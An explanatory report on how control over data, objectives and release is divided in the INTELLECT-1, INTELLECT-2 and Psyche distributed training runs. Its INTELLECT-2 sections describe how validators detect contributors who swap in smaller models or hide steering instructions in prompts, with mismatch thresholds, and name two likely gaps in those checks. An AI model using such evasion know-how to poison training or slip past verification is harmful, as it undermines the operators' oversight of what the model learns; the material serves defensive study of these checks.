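# Who controls data, objectives and release in the INTELLECT and Psyche distributed training runs

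## How a distributed training run divides work and decisions

A distributed training run trains one AI model on computers in many places, often with different owners, connected over the ordinary internet. The computers contain GPUs, the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. A large language model is usually trained by a single company on thousands of GPUs wired together in one data centre. The companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research have made the best-known attempts at distributed training.

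Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser founded Prime Intellect to pool surplus computing power from around the world for open-source models (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). In *INTELLECT–1*, the announcement of its first large run, the company invited anyone to contribute and said its goal was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "will be open-source, transparent, and accessible". It has since grown to 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Prime Intellect Raises $130 Million to Help Companies Train AI Agents*.

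Nous Research formed in 2023 to oppose centralised AI and began by adapting Meta's Llama models to follow each user's views (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Its network for training over the internet is called Psyche. In *Democratizing AI*, the company complains that concentrated computing power almost guarantees systems that follow "a closed entity's vision" of alignment, and it promises models that no single entity controls.

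Those aims combine having many parties supply the GPUs with having many parties decide what the model learns and how it behaves. The first does not imply the second, and how far they go together depends on how a run divides its work. Here, the coordinator is the organisation that designs and launches a run (Prime Intellect or Nous Research). A compute contributor is a person or company that supplies only GPUs, and a node is one machine or group of GPUs taking part in the run.

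### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the weights usually start out random. The training program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment, and calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The list of these adjustments is called the gradient. After billions or trillions of fragments, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as treating instructions as text to complete. A base model given a question may well respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

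Post-training gives the model its manner and aims. It usually begins with fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, which comes next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It matters who compares the answers, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of the original method.

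The last stage, reinforcement learning, can replace the learned judge with a program. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the program checks the answer. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a set of tasks with its scoring program is called an RL environment. According to Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a model learns form from fine-tuning, taste from preference training, and judgment against a program from this kind of reinforcement learning.

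### Why training normally needs one building

A single GPU is far too slow to pretrain a large model. The standard approach is to put a copy of the model on each of many groups of GPUs, give each group different text, and average the gradients from all groups before each model update. The copies therefore have to exchange data every few hundred milliseconds.

GPUs in a data centre can exchange gradients after every training step because the links between them carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report maximum speeds of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between their sites. For a model with 10 billion weights and two bytes for each number in the gradient, one gradient is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about a twentieth of a second on the data-centre link and 40 seconds on the fastest link between sites. GPUs that waited 40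 seconds after every step would be idle nearly all the time.

Low-communication training gets round this by having the machines talk much less often. The reference method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It involves k workers, each of them a machine or cluster with fast links inside it and slow links to the others. One round goes like this:

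1. Every worker loads the same shared weights.
2. Each worker trains its own copy, alone, for H steps on its own portion of the text. H is typically in the hundreds.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The difference records how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
4. The workers average the k differences.
5. A second optimiser, the "outer" one, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins from there.

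Write θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ for the shared weights before round t and θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ for worker i's weights at the end of it. The average difference and the update are then

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}-\theta_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)},\,\Delta^{(t)}\right).$$

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version, in which the outer optimiser subtracts the average difference multiplied by a step size η. With η = 1, the new shared model is the average of the k copies. For example, if one weight starts at 0.50 and four workers finish with 0.54, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.56, the average change is 0.03 and the shared value becomes 0.53. DiLoCo itself adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' movement into the current one.

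With eight workers and H = 500, Douillard and colleagues got slightly better predictions than fully synchronised training with the same compute and data, while communicating 500 times less. Their models had at most 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. However, Horoi and colleagues note that, for equal compute, quality drops below that of ordinary synchronised training as the number of workers or the number of steps each worker takes between synchronisations rises, because the copies drift further apart. Researchers are still working on variants, and Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) aim to improve on DiLoCo in *LACCO*. Psyche instead uses DisTrO, which heavily compresses what the machines send.

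### What a share of 1/k amounts to

Each worker's difference counts for 1/k of the average. When the portions of text differ in content, Douillard and colleagues instead weight each difference by the number of examples used to compute it. Unlike a vote, a difference does not express the machine owner's opinions. It records how the coordinator's data and objective changed the model's weights on that machine. Two owners with opposite politics who ran the same software on the same text would send back practically the same numbers.

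An owner who wanted to steer the model would have to swap in other text or forge the result. Coordinators treat either as an attack, but they may not always catch it. When Nous Research introduced Psyche, it called practical verification an open problem and warned that lax checks would allow "subtle and consistent influence by attackers".

DiLoCo's averaging does not prevent contributors from supplying their own training text, but in a typical run the coordinator chooses to supply all of it. DiLoCo descends from federated averaging, a method for training on phones and similar devices whose data cannot leave them. Federated averaging combines updates that participants compute from their own data. Douillard and colleagues also found that giving DiLoCo workers text on different subjects produced about the same final quality as splitting the text randomly.

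### Reinforcement learning on outside machines

Reinforcement learning divides work differently because much of the work is generating rollouts, which are the model's answers to tasks. A machine needs a recent copy of the weights and some tasks. It can then generate answers without communicating with other machines, and it sends back the text.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run built on this principle. Outside machines download the current weights, and a fixed formula assigns them tasks so that their owners cannot pick easy ones. Each machine writes several answers per task and scores them with the coordinator's program. Validators then check that the answers came from the right model. Accepted answers go to a cluster that the report calls "trusted centralized nodes", which is the only part of the system that changes the model. The cluster compares the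 answers to each task and adjusts the weights to favour those that scored above the rest.

| | Distributed pretraining (DiLoCo) | Distributed reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An outside machine receives | the shared weights and a portion of text | the current weights and a set of tasks |
| It computes | H training steps | answers and their scores |
| It returns | the difference in its weights | text and scores |
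| The shared weights change through | the average of all workers' differences | updates on the coordinator's cluster |

A contributor to distributed reinforcement learning thus influences the weights less directly than a DiLoCo worker does. The contributor's rollouts shape the update, but the model generates them in response to the coordinator's tasks, and the coordinator's program grades them.

### Five decisions that shape a model's values

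In both arrangements, the outside machines carry out instructions, so whoever writes the instructions controls the model. The instructions consist of five decisions about the starting model, the data, the objective, the settings and the release terms. Each decision can affect the model's values, meaning what it tends to favour, refuse, and treat as true or important.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then put three base models through five sequences of post-training and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's. Multiple-choice survey answers are a narrow stand-in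 for values, and few real training sets consist of opinions, so the mechanisms probably carry over to runs on web text or mathematics, but the size of the effects will not.

The starting model matters because its existing leaning can persist through later training. A coordinator may start from random weights or from someone else's model, as Prime Intellect did with GLM-4.5-Air-Base for *INTELLECT-3* (2025). Liu and colleagues found that preference training on a perfectly balanced dataset barely changed the leaning of models that already favoured one party. For some of these models, no mix of data in a final round of reinforcement learning restored an even balance. A second round of fine-tuning on examples restored it in every case.

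Training data determine which views a model is exposed to and how often. On questions that the training data covered, when one group supplied the larger share of the answers, the models in these experiments favored that group's answers by more than its share. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning examples largely set a model's value profile, and that widely used preference datasets barely change it afterwards because their preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference datasets built with a wider gap in values did override the earlier profile.

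The objective defines what counts as a good answer, and so what the model learns to produce. A good answer could be the most likely next word, the answer people prefer or the one that passes a test. The objective matters even when the opinions in the data stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training sequences that ended in reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance in those opinions least.

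Settings include the learning rate, the length of training, the number of solo steps H and the order of the stages, and they can change how strongly a model develops a tendency. Swapping the order of preference training and reinforcement learning changed how much the models exaggerated. Nous Research suspects that "annealing", a final phase of pretraining that makes a base model more usable, may limit its creativity. This suspicion isn't based on a measurement, but it shows that coordinators think such choices affect a model's character.

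Release terms determine which versions the public gets and what people may do with them. They therefore also determine who can change the model's values later and how far those values spread. Values can spread to other models through training. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, the smaller models picked up the larger models' leanings, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

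### Four ways a contributor might have influence

The clearest form of influence is a vote, meaning a rule under which contributors' stated preferences help settle one of the five decisions. It could be a ballot on the data mix, a seat on a committee or a veto over release. The coordinator must act on the outcome, so neither a suggestion box nor the 1/k weight in DiLoCo counts as a vote.

Contributors without a vote can still choose whether to join a run and which one to join. If coordinators compete for GPUs, this choice can shift compute from one plan to another. It can also affect how much training a model gets. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect chose a learning-rate schedule that let the amount of training text vary with the compute contributed. But contributors can only accept or decline a finished plan, and declining achieves little if no other run offers a better one.

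Contributors can also choose to leave once a run is under way. The effect depends on how easily the coordinator can continue without them, and engineers have worked hard to make that easy. When Douillard and colleagues varied the number of workers during training, the final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when it arrived. Losing a single worker therefore mainly slows the run. Contributors who left together could do more. Psyche, for instance, pauses when the number of participants falls below a minimum, so a mass exit could halt a run there until replacements arrived.

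After a run, anyone can copy the model and train it further towards other values if the coordinator has published the weights under terms that allow it. The fine-tuning results above suggest that this can work even on a model with a strong leaning. Jaghouar and colleagues released the INTELLECT-1 weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data and code, which is nearly all the material a copier could use. The copier still needs GPUs and the skill to use them, and the coordinator's original model stays unchanged. Contributors to the run have no advantage in copying it, because anyone can download the same files.

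## INTELLECT-1: a 10-billion-parameter model pretrained on donated GPUs

Between 10 October and 22 November 2024, Prime Intellect trained the language model INTELLECT-1 on GPUs from 30 compute providers. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text and code. The run started with 4 nodes and gradually grew to 14. At the peak, 112 H100 GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia were training the model at once.

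INTELLECT-1 was already weak when it came out. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it answered 37.5% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and Llama 2 13B, trained on twice as many, scored 54.8%. In *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution*, Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024) put the model about a year behind the best models of its size.

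*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, uses INTELLECT-1 as its example of "community-driven" training and Meta's Llama 3 as its example of organisational training. INTELLECT-1's community supplied GPUs, but a small group around Prime Intellect made nearly all the decisions about data, training and release.

### What contributors' machines did

At launch, anyone could contribute GPU time through Prime Intellect's platform, and the company promised easier ways to connect private hardware later. The nodes communicated over a shared private network. Every few days the team added a node, pausing the run for 30 to 60 minutes while the new node copied the current model from an active one.

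Each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes on eight H100s, and then the nodes averaged their changes using DiLoCo. The averaging took a median of 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. The nodes therefore spent 83% to 96% of their time training.

None of this work required the machine's owner to decide anything. Ecosyste.ms' *prime*, a copy of the instructions for the training software, shows how a machine gets its text. The operator runs a command specifying a dataset, how many slices to divide it into and which slice to fetch, and the program downloads the matching files. In the example, the dataset is Prime Intellect's copy of FineWeb-Edu and the machine takes slice 5 of 12. The settings for the 10-billion-weight model come from a configuration file in the same repository. A contributor who followed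 the instructions trained on text that Prime Intellect had already selected, shuffled and divided.

### A training length that could follow the donations

Contributors had some collective influence on how long the training lasted because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and it usually has to fall towards the end of a run for the model to reach its best quality. Many schedules lower it along a curve that ends at a planned final step, so the team has to decide the length of the run at the start. But Prime Intellect could not know how many GPUs people would donate.

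INTELLECT-1 used a warm-up, stable and decay (WSD) learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a final cool-down, also called annealing. The team can keep training at the constant rate while GPUs are available and begin the cool-down when it wants to finish. Prime Intellect said it chose this schedule so that the number of training tokens could depend on the compute that people contributed.

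This is the one design choice that gave contributors some influence. The sources held more than 6 trillion tokens and the run used one trillion, so more donated GPUs could have meant more training and probably a more capable model. But contributors could not direct the extra training towards particular subjects or aims. Prime Intellect also decided when to begin the cool-down, which it did at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through. The run ended at a round trillion tokens, so the company probably had its own target too.

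Prime Intellect chose the other settings on technical grounds. It trained the model from random weights, using the Llama 3 architecture and a constant learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. The team had experimented with synchronising nodes every 500 steps, but cautiously chose every 100 to get the best possible performance. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

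### The data mix and who composed it

INTELLECT-1 was trained on five public datasets. The last column gives each dataset's approximate share of the whole run, counting the first phase as 80% and the cool-down as 20%.

| Dataset | Contents | Main phase | Cool-down | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | web pages that a classifier rated as educational | 55% | 80% | 60% |
| FineWeb | English web pages with lighter filtering | 10% | 10% | 10% |
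| Stack V1 | program code | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| DCLM-baseline | web pages that passed a different classifier | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| OpenWebMath | web pages with mathematics | 5% | 0% | 4% |

Prime Intellect had planned from the start to use a "high-quality dataset" for the cool-down. Jaghouar and colleagues say they changed the proportions because the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was by then much lower on code than on ordinary text. They shifted the mix towards material that it still predicted poorly. This explains the cuts to Stack and OpenWebMath, but it does not obviously explain why they dropped DCLM, which is ordinary web text, and they give no separate reason.

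Published accounts of the data mix disagree in two places. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the announcement of the finished model, lists version 2 of the Stack, while the technical report and the model card list version 1. The card for another copy of the weights gives the dataset's name as StackV1-popular, so Prime Intellect almost certainly used version 1.

The sources also disagree about plain FineWeb. Shortly before the release, The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* named FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Stack v2 and OpenWebMath as the main sources. It left out FineWeb, although FineWeb's share in the final list is twice OpenWebMath's. A secondhand summary of the launch post gives DCLM and Stack v2 20% each. The most likely explanation is that Prime Intellect first planned a mix of those four sources, then gave half of DCLM's share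 to FineWeb and changed the version of the Stack. It is unclear whether it made these changes before training began or during the run.

Prime Intellect thanked Elie Bakouch "for his help with composing the dataset" at launch, and thanked him again at release. Bakouch, a co-author of the technical report, worked at the time for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. His Hugging Face profile now lists Prime Intellect as his affiliation. The word "help" suggests he shared the work with Prime Intellect's staff, and the company presumably had the final say over its own run.

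Hugging Face influenced the data not only through Bakouch's advice but also through FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which its researchers built. Together the two datasets made up 65% of the mix in the main phase and 90% in the cool-down, so much of INTELLECT-1's training data depended on decisions Hugging Face had made before the run began.

### How FineWeb-Edu selects its pages

FineWeb is a collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they reduced it to the educational subset:

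1. They took 460,000 random pages from one 2024 crawl and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score each page's educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt listed criteria that each added to the score. It also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.
2. They trained a far smaller and cheaper model to imitate Llama's scores, using 410,000 of the pages, and tested it on the other 50,000.
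3. They ran the small model on all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of H100 time, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. On the test pages, the small model had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that accounts for both good pages missed and bad pages let through. Here a "good" page is one that Llama scored at 3 or more, so the F1 score measures how well the small model reproduces Llama's ratings and is little evidence of whether those ratings were right.

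The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning exams and scores on other benchmarks. To check the result, they trained one small model on FineWeb and another on its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46%. A coordinator who wants high exam scores therefore has good reason to use FineWeb-Edu. However, LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, a later comparison of open datasets, ranks it below DCLM-baseline, one of the two datasets that Prime Intellect dropped for the cool-down.

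### What the filter keeps and drops

Filtering out nine-tenths of the text also changed the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues sorted samples from FineWeb and its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, by topic. The subset had much more on education and on history, culture and politics, and less on business, finance and law, on entertainment, and on travel and property.

They also measured how well models trained on each collection predicted text from other sources. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The FineWeb model generally did better on Reddit, tweets in African-American English, 4chan, Gab and the "manosphere", a group of forums largely hostile to feminism. So the filter reduces a model's exposure to extremist forums, but also to ordinary informal speech and a dialect that millions of people use.

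Topic and format appear to explain most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then matched the proportions the filter produces, without using its scores to pick individual pages. This kept up to 84% of the improvement on their tests.

Those proportions resembled the mix that the researchers found best for MMLU, which is heavy on science, technology, history and health. The best mix for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, contained more about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty. A coordinator who picks a filter for its benchmark scores therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which topics are most common in the training data.

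The filter also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

Llama's original scoring is partly at fault. When people rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a later Llama model. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made an especially large difference, and the raters were master's students, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

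There is much less evidence about viewpoints. Penedo and colleagues looked at which words tend to appear near terms for gender, religion and age. FineWeb over-represents words such as "man" and "christian", and its strongest skew was between religion and intimacy, as in "christian dating". FineWeb-Edu had fewer such associations and more that suit history and health texts, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". Word associations reveal little about opinions, and the filter experiments tested models with exams rather than questions about values. A model trained mostly on textbook-like pages will probably have a more formal, encyclopaedic outlook, but it is unknown whether it will also favour one side of a moral or political dispute.

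According to Wettig and colleagues, DCLM's filter selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. Together, this filter and the one that imitates scores from Meta's Llama selected about two-thirds of INTELLECT-1's training data.

The owners of the websites had no part in these choices either. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that websites had blocked Common Crawl from accessing by August 2025. Developers still use the dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model presented as "sovereign" that was also trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose pages Meta's model had helped to select.

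### Post-training by Arcee AI

After the distributed run, Prime Intellect worked with Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that makes models for businesses, to turn the base model into an assistant called INTELLECT-1-Instruct. Jaghouar and colleagues describe three phases, and in each one someone had to decide which version was best. They first carried out 16 fine-tuning runs, the best of which made three passes over 2.4 billion tokens. They then did 8 runs of preference training with DPO, using different combinations of datasets. Finally, they made 16 merges, each combining the weights of several trained versions into one model.

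The fine-tuning data came from 14 named datasets:

- Arcee supplied EvolKit-75k, The-Tomb and a set of outputs from Llama-3.1-405B, then Meta's largest model.
- For following instructions in general, the team used open-perfectblend, Microsoft's orca-agentinstruct and AutoIF.
- For particular skills, it used ToolACE (calling other software), Synthia coder (programming), ServiceNow's M2Lingual (other languages) and NuminaMath-TIR (mathematics).
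- Four sets on code and mathematics came from Tulu 3, a project of the Allen Institute for AI.

These datasets reflect the judgments of the companies and research groups that built them, and of the models that some of those groups used to write the examples. None is named after a contributor who gave only GPUs. Most concern skills rather than opinions, but the model also learns from the general instruction sets how to address a user and what a good answer looks like. The technical report does not name the preference datasets, which may matter less than it seems, since widely used preference data barely changed models' values in *Value Drifts*.

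The outputs from Llama-3.1-405B were logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of every possible next token. If Llama gives one token a 60% chance and another 30%, a model trained on its text learns only from the token Llama picked, whereas a model trained on its logits can learn to match all the probabilities. This is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. INTELLECT-1 used Llama 3's tokeniser, a choice made before pretraining that made it easier to use Meta's model later.

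The Llama-based design also affected the format of conversations. The loss at the start of fine-tuning was about 15 with ChatML, a common chat layout, and no beginning-of-text marker, compared with about 1.1 with Llama 3.1's layout.

Liu and colleagues found that copying a larger model can transfer its attitudes along with its skills. INTELLECT-1-Instruct may therefore have inherited some of Llama's dispositions, and with them some of Meta's choices about what a model should favour or refuse. Nobody appears to have measured this. The published tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The closest to a test of values is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.5% to 42.2%.

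On other tests, post-training raised the model's scores from 8.1% to 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 37.5% to 49.9% on MMLU. Contributors who had only supplied GPUs for pretraining had no part in choosing the material used in post-training.

### Contributors who also made decisions

Two of the organisations that donated GPUs also helped to shape the model. Arcee ran the post-training and, according to Atkins and colleagues, gave 8,200 hours of H100 time, roughly what one node of eight GPUs provides over the 42 days of the run. Hugging Face is also listed as a compute contributor, and it supplied Bakouch's help with the data mix and the largest datasets in it.

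The outside collaborators' influence probably came from expertise and working relationships rather than from donated GPUs. Arcee donated one node to a run that reached 14, yet the company shaped all of post-training. Max Ryabinin of Together AI gave research advice and became a co-author of the technical report, although Together AI is not listed as a compute contributor. Seven of the report's twelve authors worked at Prime Intellect, three at Arcee, one at Hugging Face and one at Together AI.

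Prime Intellect's model card lists 28 compute contributors, with the company itself first. A few are firms, such as Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis, but most are individuals listed under online names like mev\_pete and toptickcrypto. For nearly all of them, the only recorded contribution is compute. Some may have made suggestions in the project's public chat, but neither the launch post nor the release post describes a procedure that would have obliged Prime Intellect to follow them.

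That fits the company's request for compute. Prime Intellect's later plans included a platform where anyone could start their own training run. This would let more people become coordinators, but would not by itself give people who supply GPUs a say in someone else's run.

### Release terms

Prime Intellect released the model on 29 November 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. Contributors got the same terms as everyone else. Arcee published two of its own datasets, EvolKit-75k and the logits from Llama-3.1-405B, under the same licence, so others could inspect or reuse part of the post-training material.

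The release also let developers reverse some of the coordinator's choices. Because the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run, a developer who disliked the final data mix could take a checkpoint from before the cool-down and finish the training on other text. Few people seem to have used the base model. Prime Intellect's model card later showed 176 downloads in the previous month and one model fine-tuned from it, which may be the company's own INTELLECT-1-Instruct.

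## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning with machines anyone could add

INTELLECT-2 is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that Prime Intellect released on 11 May 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. The company started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The team did several training runs over two weeks.

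In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines generated the answers that the model learned from. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each, but at the launch of INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues said that a machine with four RTX 3090s, a graphics card made for gamers, was enough. They also said that anyone could contribute "permissionlessly", meaning without prior approval. Prime Intellect therefore had to check the contributed work, and the checks left the machines' owners very little to decide.

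### Getting a machine into the run

To add a machine, its owner installed Prime Intellect's worker software. The software checked the machine's GPUs, storage and internet connection, sent the details to a discovery service (a directory of available machines) and registered the machine on a blockchain ledger, which also recorded who owned the run. The orchestrator, the Prime Intellect server that admits machines and assigns them tasks, regularly searched the directory for new machines and sent each one an invitation. A cryptographic signature tied the invitation to that machine and run. The machine could start work once the ledger had confirmed the signature.

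Joining INTELLECT-2 was only loosely "permissionless." Prime Intellect's official guide to joining, *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs*, includes a log from a machine that ran the INTELLECT-2 software. The owner first deposits 200 test tokens supplied by the company. Registration then fails several times, at ten-second intervals, because the owner is not yet on the whitelist, before an attempt succeeds. The approval came within a minute or so, so it was probably automatic, but an operator who controls a whitelist can still refuse people. In the developers' version of the system, described in Prime Intellect's *Prime Protocol Development Setup*, someone has to add each owner to the whitelist by hand.

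A smaller run from the same month had no such step. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes pretraining a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network, where contributors sent in updates without registration or approval. The paper calls it the first truly permissionless pretraining run that its authors know of.

The owner of a machine in INTELLECT-2 chose whether to join, which run to join and what hardware to bring. People without GPUs could rent them from Prime Intellect and donate the time. For these contributors, the platform selects the GPUs and software automatically, according to the company's *Rent & Contribute Compute*.

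### One rollout from start to finish

Each rollout went through six stages:

1. **Task.** An active machine regularly signals to the orchestrator that it is still running, and the orchestrator replies with a task. In the log, the task is to download and run a software package named after the model. The owner has no choice of package, and Prime Intellect's *Contribution Guidelines* require the official worker software in unmodified form.
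2. **Weights.** The machine downloads the current weights, 62 gigabytes of them, from relay servers that the company trusts. This took 14 minutes on average. The machine then calculates a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the one from the training cluster. If they differ, it discards the file and moves on to the next version. An owner who preferred an earlier version of the model could not usefully stay with it, because the system typically rejects answers from outdated weights.
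3. **Problem.** The machine looks up which training step still needs answers, and a fixed formula selects the problems. The owner cannot pick them.
4. **Generation.** The model writes its answers. After every 32 tokens the software stores a compressed record of the model's internal state, which becomes the proof that the right model did the work. The owner supplies electricity.
5. **Scoring.** The coordinator's program scores the answers on the contributor's own machine. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution and runs code against a set of tests. The owner does not set the standard.
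6. **Upload and verdict.** The machine uploads the answers, their scores and the proofs, and an entry on the ledger alerts the validators. If they accept the file, the training cluster reads it. If they reject it, the system "slashes" the machine, which means taking away stake or credit, and evicts it from the run.

The owner could switch the machine off at any time.

The formula in the third stage shows how thoroughly the design removes choice. A computer draws "random" problems by starting from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draw. INTELLECT-2 calculated it as

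$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}.$$

For example, if a machine has the address 7,001 (real ones are far longer) and has already submitted two files for step 40, its seed for drawing problems is 7,001 × 40 + 2 = 280,042. A validator can repeat the calculation and the draw to check whether the machine answered the problems it should have. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this scheme to stop machine owners from picking easy problems or ones they had already completed. It also stops owners from favoring the problems they think are most worth learning.

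### How the validators caught substitutes

An owner could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as the large one's, or try to influence the model being trained by slipping an extra instruction into the prompt. TOPLOC, the proof from the fourth stage, addresses both.

The last layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, from which the model calculates what to write next. Changing the model's weights or any of the text so far, including a hidden instruction, changes these numbers. Storing all of them would take too much space, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest from one list in every 32 tokens and packs them, with their positions, into the coefficients of a polynomial. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduces the storage for every 32 tokens from 262 kilobytes to 258 bytes. The largest numbers are also the most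 reliable, because different types of GPU round slightly differently and rounding affects small numbers more.

The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, while the contributor's machine had to generate them one by one, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. The validator then compares its numbers with those in the proof and rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the others differ by too much on average.

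Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, tested this on four models, including INTELLECT-1-Instruct. Honest work never had more than 28 mismatches, even when the two sides used different GPUs or different software. A swapped model always had at least 125. They also tried three hidden instructions:

| Hidden instruction | Fewest mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health | 95 |
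| Avoid talking about homelessness and poverty | 74 |
| Always praise tacos | 67 |

The validator would have rejected every answer written under any of the three instructions. The one about homelessness is the closest existing test of a contributor trying to change what the model treats as important, and the validator would have rejected its answers by a wide margin. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt, or a slightly retrained copy of the model, are much harder to detect.

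TOPLOC also confirms only that the right model processed a text, not that it generated it. A machine could generate an answer with a small model, run it through the large model and submit a valid proof. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. A model assigns high probability to most tokens it generates, whereas text from a weaker model contains a second cluster of tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability.

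Another check looked for answers that stopped too early, since longer answers took more of the owner's computing time. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model gave a probability above 10%. Validators checked only a random sample of the files, usually within a minute. Owners did not know which files validators would pick, so cheating on any file risked eviction.

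### Why open entry left so little to decide

A coordinator who lets strangers add machines has to assume that some will cheat. The natural defence is to specify in advance what each machine should do and reject anything else. This check cannot distinguish cheating from good-faith disagreement. Someone who replaced algebra with medical questions, believing them more useful, would be rejected just like someone who picked easy problems to save electricity. The validators would also reject an instruction to avoid the subject of poverty or to discuss it with more care.

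Being able to join a run therefore doesn't guarantee a say in it, and INTELLECT-2 made joining possible partly by limiting contributors' say. Contributors lost only individual discretion, though. A run could in principle let them vote on a list of problems, and the same seeds and proofs would then enforce the result. INTELLECT-2 had no such vote, so the checks enforced only Prime Intellect's decisions.

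The checks probably had two gaps. The seed determined which problems the model was given but not its random choice of words, so an owner could have generated a hundred answers, all genuinely the model's, and submitted the ones they liked best. The validators also checked that scores fell within set bounds, but the technical report's list of checks does not include rescoring the answers, so a false score within those bounds might have got through. There is no sign that anyone tried either, and both would have required altering the official software.

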